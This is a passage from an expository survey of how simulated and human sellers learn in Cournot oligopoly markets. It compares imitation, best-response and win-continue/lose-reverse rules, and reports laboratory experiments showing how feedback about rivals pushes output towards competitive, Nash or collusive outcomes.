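The firms also have to detect a very small difference in profit. If all 20 firms are at the Nash outcome and one raises its output from 8.70 to 9.09 units, its profit falls by only 0.3, from about 151.2 to 150.9. An increase of 0.05 units in its rivals' combined output would reduce its profit by more than that. Because the 19 rivals are also experimenting, a firm must try a quantity many times before it can tell from its average profit whether the quantity is a good one. Hypothetical profit gives a much clearer signal, but in the wrong direction.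 At the Nash price, the same increase in output appears to raise profit by 3.3.

The simulation supports the explanation of why the earlier results differed, but it provides less evidence about where own-experience learners would end up from other starting points. All the initial quantities were between about 8.6 and 9.2, a range that barely extends beyond the Nash and competitive quantities. The collusive quantity in this market is about 4.8 units per firm, at which each would earn 476. Firms would have had to move far outside their initial range to discover that profit.

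In a follow-up paper, *Can they beat the Cournot equilibrium* (2013), Vallee and Yildizoglu studied whether simulated firms could learn to produce less than the Nash quantity. They examined random experiments, imitation and memory, and found that to do this, firms needed a long memory and had to keep it up to date. Old scores can mislead a firm if its rivals have since changed their output.

### How much the firms need to know

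Riechmann (2006), in *Cournot or Walras*, attributes the difference between imitation and own-experience learning to how rational the firms are. He argues that a firm needs a lot of information and sophistication to learn the Nash quantity, whereas the competitive outcome is a "low-rationality result". In another paper from the same year, quoted by Vallee and Yildizoglu, he adds that firms that learn individually also reach the competitive outcome if they are unaware of their influence on the price or ignore it.

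The simulations support this argument only in part. A firm that scores quantities by earned profit starts with less information than an imitator or a firm that uses hypothetical profit. It can still reach the Nash outcome, but it must gather much more information through trial and error. With 100 rounds between revisions, a full run of Vallee and Yildizoglu's simulation has 30,000 rounds, or 82 years if firms set their output once a day.

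Sophistication doesn't rank the outcomes neatly either, since even a rule as simple as win-continue, lose-reverse can lead to collusion.

### Imitators with a longer list

The results for imitation also depend on a technical setting, the length of the shared list. Vriend's list had one quantity per firm. Alkemade and colleagues tried lists of 4 to 200 quantities in their four-firm market. Each firm drew a quantity at random from the list, and the algorithm revised the list once the firms had used every quantity on it.

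With only four quantities on the list, different runs settled at different levels of output, some so high that the firms lost money. The average also depended on how many binary digits the program used. With 100 quantities, every run approached the Nash quantity of 40, even though the firms still learned from a shared list.

Alkemade and colleagues blame the poor results with short lists on a lack of variety. The quantities on a short list soon become almost identical, so the algorithm stops searching before it finds a profitable one. Computer scientists call this premature convergence.

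A longer list also weakens the spite effect. Suppose a list contains 99 entries of 40 and one of 50, and the firms use them in 25 separate games of four. The firm that produces 50 earns 1,500 and the three others in its game earn 1,200 each, but the 96 firms in the other games earn 1,600 each. The average for all the entries of 40 is about 1,588, so selection now works against 50. Producing more still harms the other firms in the same game, but most of the entries competing for places on the list are used in other games, where it doesn't affect profits.

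This explanation may be incomplete. Alkemade and colleagues also ran a version in which firms compared themselves only with their direct opponents, which should have restored the spite effect. With 100 quantities on the list, output still moved towards the Nash level when the algorithm used crossover and mutation as well as selection. That version used a mutation rate of 0.1, ten times the rate in the main simulations.

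The economists later found an error in how their programs carried out mutation and published a correction in *Robust Evolutionary Algorithm Design for Socio-Economic Simulation* (Alkemade, La Poutré and Amman, 2008). Their main conclusion, that firms sharing a list can overcome the spite effect and earn high profits, still held. But some individual runs differed greatly from those in the earlier papers.

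In a comment, Waltman and van Eck (2008) note that the corrected simulations showed much less premature convergence than the originals. They attribute the rest to the use of binary numbers, because it disappeared when they repeated the simulations without binary numbers. They also suggest that Vega-Redondo's result might change if there were more competing strategies than firms.

Waltman, van Eck and colleagues (2009), in *Economic Modeling Using Evolutionary Algorithms*, tested how using binary numbers affects output in the same four-firm market. They wrote five versions of the algorithm, each with one quantity per firm, and ran each version 100 times, for 10,000 rounds each time. In the three versions without binary numbers, average output settled around the competitive quantity of 50 units per firm. In the two versions with binary numbers, it settled at 47, 50 or 64.

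The reason is that two neighbouring quantities can look very different in binary. In seven digits, 47 is 0101111 and 48 is 0110000, so the program has to flip five digits to move from 47 to 48. If all four firms produce 47 and the program flips any single digit of one firm's quantity, that firm earns less than the other three, and selection removes the new quantity.

At 64 units each, the price is zero and every firm loses 3,584 per round, but firms can stay there for a long time. In binary, 64 is 1000000, so flipping one digit produces either zero or a larger quantity, which loses even more. A firm that produces nothing loses nothing, but the resulting rise in price lets each of the others earn 512. Selection therefore favours 64 over zero, and the losses soon return. Waltman and colleagues regard these outcomes as artefacts of the program, because no real firm chooses its output by flipping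 binary digits.

Their results support Vriend's finding that imitators reach the competitive outcome when the list has one quantity per firm. They did not test longer lists, so their results don't show when imitators reach the Nash outcome instead. Waltman and van Eck argue that the right length depends on the market being modelled, and that economists should choose it using data from real markets or laboratory experiments.

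*An individual evolutionary learning model meets Cournot* (Arifovic, Diao and Hanaki, 2023) added concern for other players' payoffs to an own-experience model and fitted it to data from a laboratory market with three human players. The model predicted that the number of players would affect behaviour when they received detailed feedback, but not when they saw only aggregate results. In the experiments reported in the published version (2025), the number of players affected behaviour with both kinds of feedback.

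## Laboratory markets: what sellers see and whom they copy

In a laboratory market, people act as firms and are paid according to their profits. The experimenter can't tell them how to learn, but can decide what they see. Sellers can't copy a more successful rival if they see only their own profits, or calculate a best response if they know nothing about demand. In several experiments, sellers who saw each rival's output and profit produced more than those who did not. But few people followed a single learning rule closely, and the results depended on details such as the number of firms and the range of quantities they could choose.

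### Knowledge of the market and of rivals

Huck, Normann and Oechssler (1997; published 1999), in *Learning in Cournot Oligopoly*, compared five combinations of information in the four-firm version of the example market. Total output in this version is 49.5 at the collusive outcome, 79.2 at the Nash outcome and 99 at the competitive outcome. The 120 participants, recruited at Humboldt University in Berlin, played in fixed groups of four for 40 rounds, with six groups for each combination.

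In each round, a participant had a two-in-three chance that they could change their quantity. These random pauses allow best responders to settle at the Nash outcome. In simulations that began with random quantities, this took about 27 rounds on average, so 40 rounds gave best responders a fair chance to reach it.

| Knowledge of demand and costs | Information about rivals after each round | Average total output, last 20 rounds |
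|---|---|---|
| Complete | Their total output | 82.6 |
| Complete | Each rival's output and profit | 91.6 |
| Partial | Each rival's output and profit | 96.4 |
| None | Each rival's output and profit | 138.9 |
| None | Nothing | 93.6 |

Participants with complete knowledge also had a calculator that found the best response to any total output by their rivals. Those with partial knowledge knew only that the price fell as total output rose, and that conditions were constant and the same for every firm.

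More knowledge of the market lowered output, and more information about rivals raised it. The clearest evidence for the second effect comes from the two groups with complete knowledge of the market, which differed only in whether firms saw their rivals' individual results. When they did, the four firms together produced an average of 91.6 units instead of 82.6, which lowered the price from 17.4 to 8.4. At these outputs, their combined profit falls by half, from about 1,357 to 678.

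Participants who saw only their own profits had to learn from their own experience. Two of their six groups settled almost exactly at the Nash outcome, and none reached the collusive outcome that theory predicts for firms using win-continue, lose-reverse. About 79% of these participants' decisions fit that rule, but the test was lenient, because leaving the quantity unchanged also counted as a fit. Huck and colleagues add that theory predicts collusion only if every firm follows the rule, and that a single exception can change the outcome.

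Collusion failed in the other groups too. Some participants cut their output to about 12 units, the collusive quantity, but eventually gave up as their rivals took advantage of the higher price. The price exceeded the collusive level of 50.5 in only 12 of 1,200 observations.

To see how individuals learned, the economists measured how far each participant moved towards the best response, the most profitable firm's quantity and the rivals' average quantity. Participants with complete knowledge who saw individual results moved an estimated 37%, 11% and 34% of the distance to these targets, respectively. The effect of the most profitable firm's quantity was statistically significant for only six of these 24 people. The economists suggest that a minority of pure imitators may have caused the higher output.

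### Starting points and confusing information

Participants' starting quantities may explain some of the high outputs in the table. People who know nothing about demand and can choose any quantity from 0 to 100 may well begin near 50. If four firms each do so, they produce about 200 units in total, roughly twice the competitive total. The participants who saw their rivals' results but knew nothing about the market made losses in almost every round. Huck and colleagues suspected that these participants had not understood the situation, so they added the version with partial knowledge.

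That version came close to the competitive outcome, but this does not prove that participants reached it by imitation. Bosch-Domènech and Vriend, in the published version of *Imitation of Successful Behaviour in Cournot Markets* (2003), point out that firms reducing their output from a very high level reach the competitive quantity before the other benchmarks. Their losses also end there, so they have less reason to keep cutting. This objection is weaker for participants with complete knowledge, who could use the calculator from the start.

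Bosch-Domènech and Vriend tested the common belief that people copy more when a problem is harder to understand. They had 126 students in Barcelona play in markets with two or three firms for 22 rounds. The students could produce only whole units, from 8 to 32, so someone who started in the middle would produce 20, close to the Nash quantity.

In the easy version, the students had unlimited time and a table showing the profits from every combination of outputs. In the hard version, they had one minute per decision and had to work with long lists of prices and costs. The screen showed every firm's profit and marked the most successful firm with asterisks. The hardest version also left out the list of prices. The students could work out much the same information in every version, but in the harder versions copying the leader was easier relative to calculating.

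| Version | Two firms: average output per firm | Three firms: average output per firm |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 18.2 | 23.7 |
| Hard | 23.4 | 24.3 |
| Hardest | 22.4 | 26.4 |
| Benchmarks (collusive, Nash, competitive) | 15, 20, 30 | 15, 22, 30 |

These averages are for the last two rounds, when subjects were paid ten times as much for their profits. The higher stakes gave colluding firms a strong reason to cheat, which probably raised output. In the hard version with two firms, average output rose from 19.4 in round 20 to 23.6 in round 22. Output was still significantly below the competitive level in every version.

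The students could find the competitive quantity when they had a reason to. In a separate session with two firms, only the firm with the higher profit in each round earned money, apart from ties. Every student chose the competitive quantity, 30, in the last two rounds. Theory predicts this choice for firms that care only about earning more than their rival.

In the more difficult versions, students' choices varied more and followed best responses less closely. Bosch-Domènech and Vriend attribute the higher output mainly to this confusion, because they found no increase in imitation. But in their statistical model of whether students raised or lowered output, the direction of the most profitable firm's quantity had more weight than the direction of the best response, even in the easy version. The results are stronger evidence against the idea that confusion increases imitation than against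 the idea that students imitate at all.

The two experiments also differed in the number of firms and the maximum quantity. Bosch-Domènech and Vriend simulated imitators under 3,600 combinations of settings and found that a higher maximum raised average output, while more firms brought markets closer to the competitive outcome. Both differences could help explain why the sellers in Berlin produced more.

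### Markets where sellers set prices

In a second study, *Does information about competitors' actions increase or decrease competition in experimental oligopoly markets?* (1998, published in 2000), Huck, Normann and Oechssler asked whether information about rivals has the same effect when sellers choose prices instead of quantities. They again compared markets where sellers saw each rival's results with markets where they did not, and all participants fully knew demand and costs. The averages and standard deviations for the last 20 rounds of the quantity-setting half are identical to those in the earlier study, so this half is not an independent confirmation of it.

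The price-setting markets had four firms selling similar but not identical goods, so a firm that charged more than its rivals lost only some of its customers. Each unit cost 2 to make. The collusive price was 151 and the Nash price was 39.25. The economists proved that firms following imitate-the-best, with occasional mistakes, would end up at 31.8. This is below the Nash price, but it is still well above cost because each firm keeps some loyal customers.

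The spite effect works through price cuts here. If all four firms charge 39.25, each earns about 3,238. If one lowers its price to 35, its profit falls to about 3,195, but it draws customers from the others, whose profits fall further, to about 3,132. The firm would raise its price again if it compared this profit with its earlier one, but rivals that copy the most profitable firm would cut their prices too.

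In the last 20 of 40 rounds, the average price was 45.2 when participants saw only their rivals' average price, and 41.3 when they saw individual results. The difference is in the direction the imitation model predicts, but it was not statistically significant. Huck and colleagues were puzzled that the extra information mattered in one kind of market but not in the other.

Part of the answer may be that the effect is harder to detect with prices. The Nash and imitation benchmarks are only 7.5 apart, while average prices typically differed by about 5 or 6 from group to group. In the quantity-setting markets, the two benchmarks are almost 20 units apart, and the groups differed by roughly 2 to 6. With only six groups for each kind of information, an experiment could easily miss a modest effect on prices.

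The results also bear on whether regulators should let firms see each other's data. The economist George Stigler argued in 1964 that cartels break down because members cut prices secretly, which suggests that publishing firms' prices helps cartels survive. Denmark's competition authority nevertheless published the prices that individual concrete producers charged, hoping to increase competition. Albæk, Møllgaard and Overgaard (1997) found that prices then rose by 15–20%, and the authority stopped publishing them. A firm that sees a rival's data can copy the rival, but it can also check whether the rival is keeping to a collusive price.

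### Following the firm that sets a good example

Offerman, Potters and Sonnemans (2002), in *Imitation and Belief Learning in an Oligopoly Experiment*, tested whether information about rivals can lead to collusion as well as competition. Bigoni (2008), in *Information and Learning in Oligopoly*, describes their design. Three firms sold the same good for 100 rounds, and all participants had complete information about the market. After each round, some participants learned only total output, some each firm's quantity, and some each firm's quantity and profit.

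Each kind of feedback suits a different way of learning. A seller who sees total output can play a best response, a rule that predicts the Nash outcome. Seeing firms' profits lets a seller imitate the most profitable one, which predicts the competitive outcome. A seller who sees individual quantities can also follow what Offerman and his colleagues call the exemplary firm, the one whose quantity would produce the highest joint profit if every firm adopted it.

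Suppose both firms in the two-firm example market produce 33 units, and one then cuts its output to 30. It earns 1,080 and its rival earns 1,188, so under imitate-the-best it would go back to 33. But the smaller producer is the exemplary firm, because the two firms would earn 2,340 together if both produced 30, compared with 2,178 if both produced 33. If firms follow the exemplary firm, the rival also cuts its output to 30. If one firm instead raises its output to 40, its rival does not follow, because they would earn only 1,520 together if both produced 40. Bigoni and Fort (2013), in *Information and Learning in Oligopoly*, note that if all firms follow the exemplary firm, the collusive outcome is the only stochastically stable one.

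The two rules lead to opposite outcomes because firms use different criteria to choose which firm to copy. Under imitate-the-best, they copy the firm whose action earned the most when others acted differently, while under the exemplary rule they copy the firm whose action would earn everyone the most if all firms took it.

The results broadly matched these predictions. When participants saw only total output, markets settled only at the Nash outcome. The collusive outcome was a stable resting point when participants saw individual quantities, whether or not they also saw profits. The competitive outcome was common only when participants saw profits.

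Participants knew the market, so those who saw each firm's quantity could in principle have calculated its profit. Showing the profits on screen made this calculation unnecessary, which seems to have been enough to change the outcome. Something similar may have happened in Barcelona, where students in the easy version saw rivals' quantities but had to look up the profits. With two firms, the collusive quantity was their most common choice in the last two rounds.

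Averages can hide such differences between markets. Huck and colleagues, citing a 1997 version of the study, report that total quantities were at or below the Nash level even when participants saw profits. If some markets approach the competitive outcome and others the collusive one, their average can be near the Nash level even though few individual markets are.

Copying a profitable rival also requires firms to be comparable. Bigoni describes an experiment by Rassenti and colleagues (2000) in which five firms with different, private costs competed for 75 rounds. Showing participants each rival's output, rather than only the total, had no significant effect on total output. Participants didn't know their rivals' costs, so they couldn't tell which rival was earning the most, and a low-cost firm's output might have been unprofitable for a firm with higher costs.

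### What sellers choose to look up

Most of these studies use the quantities people choose to infer how they learn. Bigoni and Fort also recorded which information their participants looked at. They had 48 students in Bologna play in four-firm markets for 40 rounds. The collusive quantity was 10 units per firm, the Nash quantity was 16 and the competitive quantity was 20.

The screen always showed the previous round's profits. Participants had to click separate buttons to see each rival's last quantity, the rivals' total output over time, their own past quantities and profits, or a profit calculator. They could open only one window at a time and had 30 seconds to decide, so they had to choose which information to look at.

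Average output was 17.6 units, between the Nash quantity and the competitive quantity of 20, and it was significantly higher in the last 20 rounds than in the first 20. The share of participants who looked up individual rivals' quantities also rose by about ten percentage points. The competitive quantity was the most common choice in the last 20 rounds. Participants chose the collusive quantity only 5.4% of the time.

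Bigoni and Fort classified the 48 participants by the information they spent the most time looking at. Twenty-nine looked mainly at what they needed to work out a best response, 14 at what they needed to copy their rivals' average, and two at their own past results. The other three fitted no category. Nobody looked mainly at what they needed to copy the most profitable rival, although participants' choices moved partly toward that rival's.

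The information people looked at also helped predict their choices. The best response had the most influence on those who gathered the information needed for it, while both kinds of imitation had more influence on those who mainly looked at the information needed to copy the average. But the method probably understates learning from own experience because, as Bigoni and Fort acknowledge, people may remember their own recent quantities and profits and so not look them up.

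*What Do You Want to Know?* (Bigoni, 2009) reports a related experiment in which 23 students in Stockholm each competed against three computer programs in the same market. Each student's three programs all used the same rule, but the rule differed between students. The table compares the students' average output with their best response to the programs' average output.

| Rule the three programs used | Average output per program | Student's average output | Best response to the programs' average |
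|---|---|---|---|
| Win-continue, lose-reverse | 13.0 | 19.1 | 20.5 |
| Best response | 15.6 | 18.0 | 16.7 |
| Imitate-the-best | 18.5 | 14.7 | 12.3 |

The students produced more against programs that held back and less against programs that produced a lot. Programs using win-continue, lose-reverse would have approached 10 units each if all four firms had followed the rule. With a student who did not follow it, the programs produced more than that, and the student took the largest share of the market. Imitating programs did well because they kept their output high and the students produced less in response.

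These students also paid little attention to their own past results. They spent most of their time looking at each firm's quantity and profit in the last round. When they did so, their next choice was less likely to follow the best response. Bigoni concludes that people try to respond well to their rivals but are tempted to copy a rival they see doing better.

### Copying rivals or people in other markets

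In all these experiments, participants could copy only their own rivals. But a shopkeeper can also copy a successful shop in another town. In *Imitation: Theory and Experimental Evidence*, Apesteguia, Huck and Oechssler (2007) argue that whom people copy matters more than the exact rule they use for copying. Firms that copy their rivals end up at the competitive outcome, while firms that copy others in the same position in separate markets end up at the Nash outcome.

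Suppose there are many two-firm markets like the example market, each with a firm A and a firm B, and every firm produces 33 units. In one market, A raises its output to 40, which lowers its profit from 1,089 to 1,040. As before, B loses more and would copy A if it looked only at its rival. But the A firms in other markets compare the 1,040 with their own 1,089 and do not copy the change. The A that raised its output sees that the other A firms earn more and goes back to 33.

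The harm to B no longer makes A's move look successful, because it does not affect the firms that A compares itself with. A longer shared list can weaken the spite effect in genetic algorithms for the same reason. If all the B firms produce the same quantity, the A firms are in effect running several trials of the same decision at once. By copying the most successful A firm, each A firm learns what it would have learned by trying those quantities itself.

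Such firms also move away from the collusive outcome. If all firms produce 24.75 units and one A firm raises its output to 30, it earns 1,328 while the other A firms earn 1,225, so they copy it. The Nash outcome is the only one where no firm can earn more than its counterparts by changing its quantity alone.

The comparison becomes less reliable when the B firms differ. An A firm that produces 30 units against a rival producing 24.75 earns 1,328. Another A firm, which produces 33 against a rival that also produces 33, earns 1,089 and may copy the 30. But the first firm earned more because its rival produced less. If the second firm produced 30 against its own rival, its profit would fall to 1,080.

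Apesteguia, Huck and Oechssler tested the theory in a laboratory task that they did not present as a market. Some participants saw only their direct rivals, some saw only people in the same role in other groups, and some saw both. This information had significant effects, in line with the theory. Participants who saw only their rivals behaved more competitively than those who saw only people in the same role elsewhere. Participants did not copy automatically, but they were more likely to copy someone the more that person's payoff exceeded their own.

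### Keeping up with average profits

Firms can also end up colluding if they compare their profits with those of firms in other markets but don't copy those firms' quantities. In *Keeping up with the Joneses* (2000), the economist Huw Dixon modelled an economy with many two-firm markets. A firm keeps its current action if it earns at least the average profit across the whole economy. If it earns less, it tries a different action, for example because its shareholders demand a better return.

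Suppose half the example markets are at the collusive outcome, where each firm earns 1,225, and half are at the Nash outcome, where each earns 1,089. The average is 1,157. Firms in the Nash markets earn less than this, so they start experimenting, although neither firm in a market could raise its profit by changing its quantity alone. When both firms in a market happen to reach the collusive quantities, they earn at least the average and stop experimenting. This raises the average, which leaves firms in the remaining markets further below it.

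A firm can earn up to 1,378 by cheating on a collusive partner, but only temporarily, because the partner's profit drops to 919, below the average, and the partner must then try something else. As the average approaches 1,225, both firms in a market can be satisfied only at the collusive outcome, because no other pair of quantities lets both earn that much.

The crucial assumption is that satisfied firms stop experimenting. If they kept trying new quantities, as Vega-Redondo's firms do, they would repeatedly find that cheating raises their profits. Bosch-Domènech and Vriend mention an earlier paper by Dixon and two colleagues as a possible clue to why their participants did not drift to the competitive outcome. But those participants saw only their own market, so they had no economy-wide average to keep up with.

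### Inferring a learning rule from choices

Similar choices can result from different ways of learning. In the Barcelona experiment, one three-firm market in the hard version looked like a textbook case of imitation, averaging 29.8 units per firm in the last two rounds, almost exactly the competitive quantity. Bosch-Domènech and Vriend found, from the individual choices, that one student in this market never chose the previous round's most profitable quantity in 21 opportunities. Another did so twice, once after a round in which all three firms had earned the same. The third did so six times, but in four of these the most profitable quantity had been the student's own.

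Conversely, other behaviour can look like imitation. A firm that matches a rival's increase in output may be copying a success or punishing the rival in the hope of restoring cooperation. Both motives produce the same choice in that round, but punishment can eventually lead to collusion. When two colluding firms both keep producing 15 units, their behaviour fits imitate-the-best, copying the average and repeating the last choice equally well.

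Estimates of how strongly people move towards their rivals can also be positive when nobody is imitating. Suppose a seller ignores everyone else and picks a random number between 20 and 40 each round. After choosing 40, the seller will almost certainly choose less next time, and the rivals' average was probably below 40 too, so the seller appears to move towards them. Records of what people look up help to rule out such cases, but they can't show how people used what they saw.

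Most of these experiments were also short compared with the processes they were designed to test. Vega-Redondo's result describes a very long run in which mistakes are rare, while most of the markets lasted between 22 and 40 rounds. Huck and colleagues chose 40 partly because they feared that participants in a longer experiment would get bored and make pointless choices. Bosch-Domènech and Vriend added 12 rounds to their more difficult versions and saw no move towards the competitive outcome, but in later experiments with 1,200 rounds, output could change direction long after round 40.

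## Twelve hundred rounds: from imitation to collusion

Friedman and colleagues gave their participants 1,200 rounds instead of a few dozen. Output first rose towards the competitive level, as in the shorter experiments, but began to fall after about 50 rounds. In two-firm markets it fell below the Nash quantity and ended close to the collusive one. The participants were still copying one another at the end, but in a different way.

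### The experiment

The 72 participants, students at the University of California, Santa Cruz, played in markets of two or three firms. They played three blocks of 400 rounds, with new rivals in each block. Each round lasted four seconds, so all 1,200 took less than two hours. A participant's quantity stayed the same until they changed it, so they could pause to think. After each round, a graph showed every firm's quantity and profit. Participants knew that the same profit rule applied to everyone in every round, but they didn't know what the rule was. Their instructions mentioned only strategies and earnings, not firms or prices.

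The price was 120 divided by total quantity, each unit cost 10 points to make, and each firm received an extra 10 points per round. Buyers therefore spent 120 points per round however much the firms produced, so the firms' combined profit was highest when they produced as little as possible.

| | Two firms: median quantity | Median profit | Three firms: median quantity | Median profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
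| Rounds 1–50 | 4.54 | 23.7 | 3.46 | 16.5 |
| Rounds 1–400 | 3.17 | 35.5 | 3.11 | 18.7 |
| Rounds 401–800 | 0.57 | 63.1 | 2.74 | 21.2 |
| Rounds 801–1,200 | 0.28 | 68.5 | 2.08 | 26.7 |
| *Competitive outcome* | 6 | 10 | 4 | 10 |
| *Nash outcome* | 3 | 40 | 2.67 | 23.3 |
| *Collusive outcome* | 0.1 | 69 | 0.1 | 49 |

Two-firm markets colluded despite a strong incentive to cheat. A firm whose rival produces 0.1 units can raise its profit from 69 to about 109 by playing its best response. In the linear example market, the same kind of cheating raises profit by only an eighth. Three-firm markets ended up producing less than the Nash quantity, but most were still far from full collusion.

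The two-firm markets were less uniform than the medians suggest. Mean output in the last block was 1.34 units, well above the median of 0.28, so a minority of choices must have been much higher. The slider may also have helped participants collude, because the collusive quantity was at its left end and the competitive quantity at its right end. Participants could find the collusive quantity by dragging the slider all the way to the left, and a random move away from the competitive quantity could only lower output.

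Fifty rounds took just over three minutes here and more than an hour in earlier studies, yet behaviour in those rounds was similar. Friedman and colleagues concluded that people need many rounds of feedback to change their behaviour, not just more time to think. In *Learning through period and physical time*, Backhaus, Huck and colleagues (2022) later varied the length of the rounds and found that both the number of rounds and the elapsed time matter.

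### How the participants' rule changed

To find out what participants were doing, the economists related each change in a participant's quantity to what that participant had just seen:

change in quantity = a + b₁ × (rivals' average − own quantity) + b₂ × (highest quantity − own quantity) + b₃ × s

The variable s is +1 if the participant's quantity and profit last moved in the same direction, −1 if they moved in opposite directions, and 0 if either stayed the same. The weight b₁ measures matching, which means moving towards the rivals' average whatever they earn. The weight b₂ measures imitate-the-best, because no firm could earn more than the largest producer in a market where the price could not fall below the unit cost. The weight b₃ is the size of the step that participants took in the direction required under win-continue, lose-reverse. The constant a allows for a general trend.

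| Weight | Two firms: first 50 rounds | Two firms: last 50 | Three firms: first 50 rounds | Three firms: last 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitate-the-best (b₂) | 0.59 | 0.10 | 0.66 | 0.00 |
| Matching (b₁) | 0.01 | 0.32 | −0.05 | 0.56 |
| Win-continue, lose-reverse (b₃) | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.09 |

With two firms, if the rival produces one unit more than the participant, both copying terms apply and together raise the participant's quantity by 0.60 units in the first 50 rounds and 0.42 in the last 50. If the rival produces one unit less, the participant's own quantity is the highest, so only matching applies. It lowers the participant's quantity by 0.01 units in the first 50 rounds and 0.32 in the last 50. Participants thus followed a rival's increases throughout but followed its cuts only later. Their tendency to learn from their own last result was equally strong at the start and end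 of the experiment.

Such estimates can confuse one rule with another, so Friedman and colleagues ran the same analysis on simulated firms whose rules they knew. The analysis distinguished matching from imitate-the-best well, but it also detected best response in firms that never used it. They therefore left best response out of the equation. Without it, simulated best responders in two-firm markets looked largely like matchers, so the omission would be serious if participants had played best responses.

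A quiz at the end of some sessions helps to rule this out. Participants saw a rival's quantity and two options for their own, and earned 50 cents for each correct choice. After 1,200 rounds, all 12 participants from two-firm markets still thought that 6 units would earn more than 3 against a rival producing the Nash quantity of 3. Producing 6 would earn them 30 points, while producing 3, the best response, would earn 40. But producing 6 would leave the rival with only 20 points, so their answer is the one they would reach by comparing their earnings with the rival's.

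In the theory of firms that choose how to learn, the alternative to imitation was best response. These participants stopped using imitate-the-best but did not switch to best response, which may be why output did not settle at the Nash quantity.

### Why moving together leads to collusion

Win-continue, lose-reverse can lower output even if firms don't know their best responses. In the linear two-firm market, suppose both firms cut output from 33 to 30. Each earns 1,170 instead of 1,089, so both keep cutting. At 27 units each earns 1,215 and at 24 each earns 1,224, but at 21 each earns only 1,197, so both start raising output again. Their output then moves up and down around the collusive quantity of 24.75.

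The general condition is easy to derive. If both firms cut output by a small amount, the price rises by twice that amount. Each firm gains this increase on every unit it still sells, but loses the margin between price and cost on the units it no longer sells. The cut therefore pays if

2 × own quantity > price − unit cost.

When the firms produce equal quantities, this is true above 24.75 units each. If only one firm cuts its output, the price rises by half as much, and the cut pays only if

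own quantity > price − unit cost.

This is true only when each firm produces more than 33 units, the Nash quantity. A firm using the rule doesn't know whether its rival has also changed its output. When both cut output at once, each firm attributes the combined effect to its own decision.

Firms that take turns don't make this mistake. Suppose both produce 24 and A alone raises its output to 27. A's profit rises from 1,224 to 1,296, while B's falls to 1,152. When B also goes to 27, its profit rises to 1,215. A then goes to 30 and earns 1,260. Each increase raises the profit of the firm that makes it until both produce 33, where each earns 1,089. If A then tries 36, its profit falls to 1,080, so it returns to 33.

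Firms that move simultaneously must also end up moving in the same direction. The table shows two firms that start with different quantities and both begin by cutting them.

| Round | A's quantity | B's quantity | A's profit | B's profit | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | 24 | 1,404 | 936 | Both cut |
| 2 | 33 | 21 | 1,485 | 945 | Both cut |
| 3 | 30 | 18 | 1,530 | 918 | A cuts, B raises |
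| 4 | 27 | 21 | 1,377 | 1,071 | Both raise |
| 5 | 30 | 24 | 1,350 | 1,080 | A cuts, B raises |
| 6 | 27 | 27 | 1,215 | 1,215 | Both raise |
| 7 | 30 | 30 | 1,170 | 1,170 | Both cut |

B turns back first because it sells less and so gains less from a rise in price. From round 7 the firms move together.

Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2004), in *Through Trial and Error to Collusion*, stress that the firms reach the joint profit maximum without any way to coordinate or punish. Huck and colleagues found that the rule also leads to cooperation in a version of the prisoner's dilemma where players adjust their probability of cooperating in small steps.

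Small changes to the rule can alter the result. If one firm takes steps twice as large as the others', total output is still collusive, but that firm ends up producing twice as much as each of the others. In an early version of the paper, the economists also tried steps equal to the last change in profit divided by the last change in quantity. Their numerical solutions of an approximation to this rule ended at the Nash outcome. Under this rule, a firm can stop only when a small change in its own quantity no longer affects its profit, and the Nash condition is met when this is true of both firms.

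Random shocks can also disrupt collusion. Izquierdo and Izquierdo (2015), in *The “Win-Continue, Lose-Reverse” Rule in Cournot Oligopolies*, added small random shocks to each firm's costs or income. Independent shocks typically pushed output towards the Nash outcome, mainly because the firms stopped moving in step. Shared shocks disrupted collusion much less. When both firms in the example move from 24 to 27, each loses only 9 of its 1,224 in profit, so a fall in costs of 10 in the same round would make the increase in output look like a success.

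A related paper, *The “Win-Continue, Lose-Reverse” Rule in Oligopolies* (2015), adds that other strategies can easily exploit the rule. For example, a firm using the rule cuts back when a rival keeps its output high, just as a best responder does.

### Matching as punishment

Matching alone does not push firms towards any particular level of output. If two firms copy each other exactly, they stay where they are when their quantities are equal and keep swapping quantities when they differ. But partial matching brings firms' quantities together, and without that, win-continue, lose-reverse cannot bring output down. Friedman and colleagues argue that the two rules together took participants from near the competitive outcome into collusion.

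Matching also makes cheating costly. Suppose both firms in the linear market produce the collusive quantity of 24.75, and A raises its output to 37.125 for one round. A earns an extra 153 in that round. In the next round, A returns to 24.75 but B matches the earlier increase, so A earns 306 less than before it cheated. If A stays at 24.75, B follows it down and both profits recover. B needs no knowledge of demand or best responses to punish and forgive A in this way.

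If a firm expects its rival to match every change, it should act as if both firms always produced the same quantity. Its profit is then (99 − 2q) × q, which is highest at the collusive quantity. Win-continue, lose-reverse leads to the same quantity, although a firm using it doesn't expect its rival to match its changes.

The participants' behaviour followed this pattern. After someone broke away from collusion, every firm almost always earned less than its Nash profit for a time before collusion resumed. In two-firm markets, the average collusive spell grew from 24 rounds in the first block to 174 in the last, and the average time outside collusion after a defection fell from 68 rounds to 14. In three-firm markets, collusive spells also grew, from 3 rounds to 67, but recovery still took 90 rounds in the last block.

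People in this experiment stopped using profits to choose which quantity to copy. This does not show them giving up imitation for own-experience learning, because matching is a form of copying. A matcher does not compare profits, so the spite effect cannot influence which quantity they choose.

The estimates do not show why participants matched. Some may have copied out of habit, and others to punish increases and reward cuts. In some markets, one participant cut output first, apparently to show the others that higher profits were possible. Collusion also tended to break down just before the end of a block, when little time was left for punishment. This suggests at least some participants were thinking ahead.

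### Markets with four firms

Oechssler and colleagues repeated the experiment in Heidelberg with the linear market, running six markets with two firms and six with four. The participants again saw everyone's quantities and profits but not the profit rule. They kept the same rivals for all 1,200 rounds, which should have made collusion easier.

| | Two firms: mean quantity | Four firms: mean quantity |
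|---|---|---|
| Rounds 1–50 | 37.2 | 29.1 |
| Rounds 1–400 | 34.8 | 25.6 |
| Rounds 401–800 | 29.5 | 22.8 |
| Rounds 801–1,200 | 29.3 | 22.2 |
| *Benchmarks (collusive, Nash, competitive)* | 24.75, 33, 49.5 | 12.4, 19.8, 24.75 |

The two-firm markets became fairly collusive on average, but hardly any were close to the average of 29.3. Three sustained the collusive outcome and three settled near Nash. The collusive quantity in these markets is not at the end of the slider, so the three collusive markets also show that the earlier result did not depend on it being there.

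In the four-firm markets, output stopped falling after about 600 rounds and stayed above the Nash quantity on average. Three markets remained near the competitive outcome. The other three reached the Nash outcome at times, and one of them came close to collusion around round 800 before returning to Nash.

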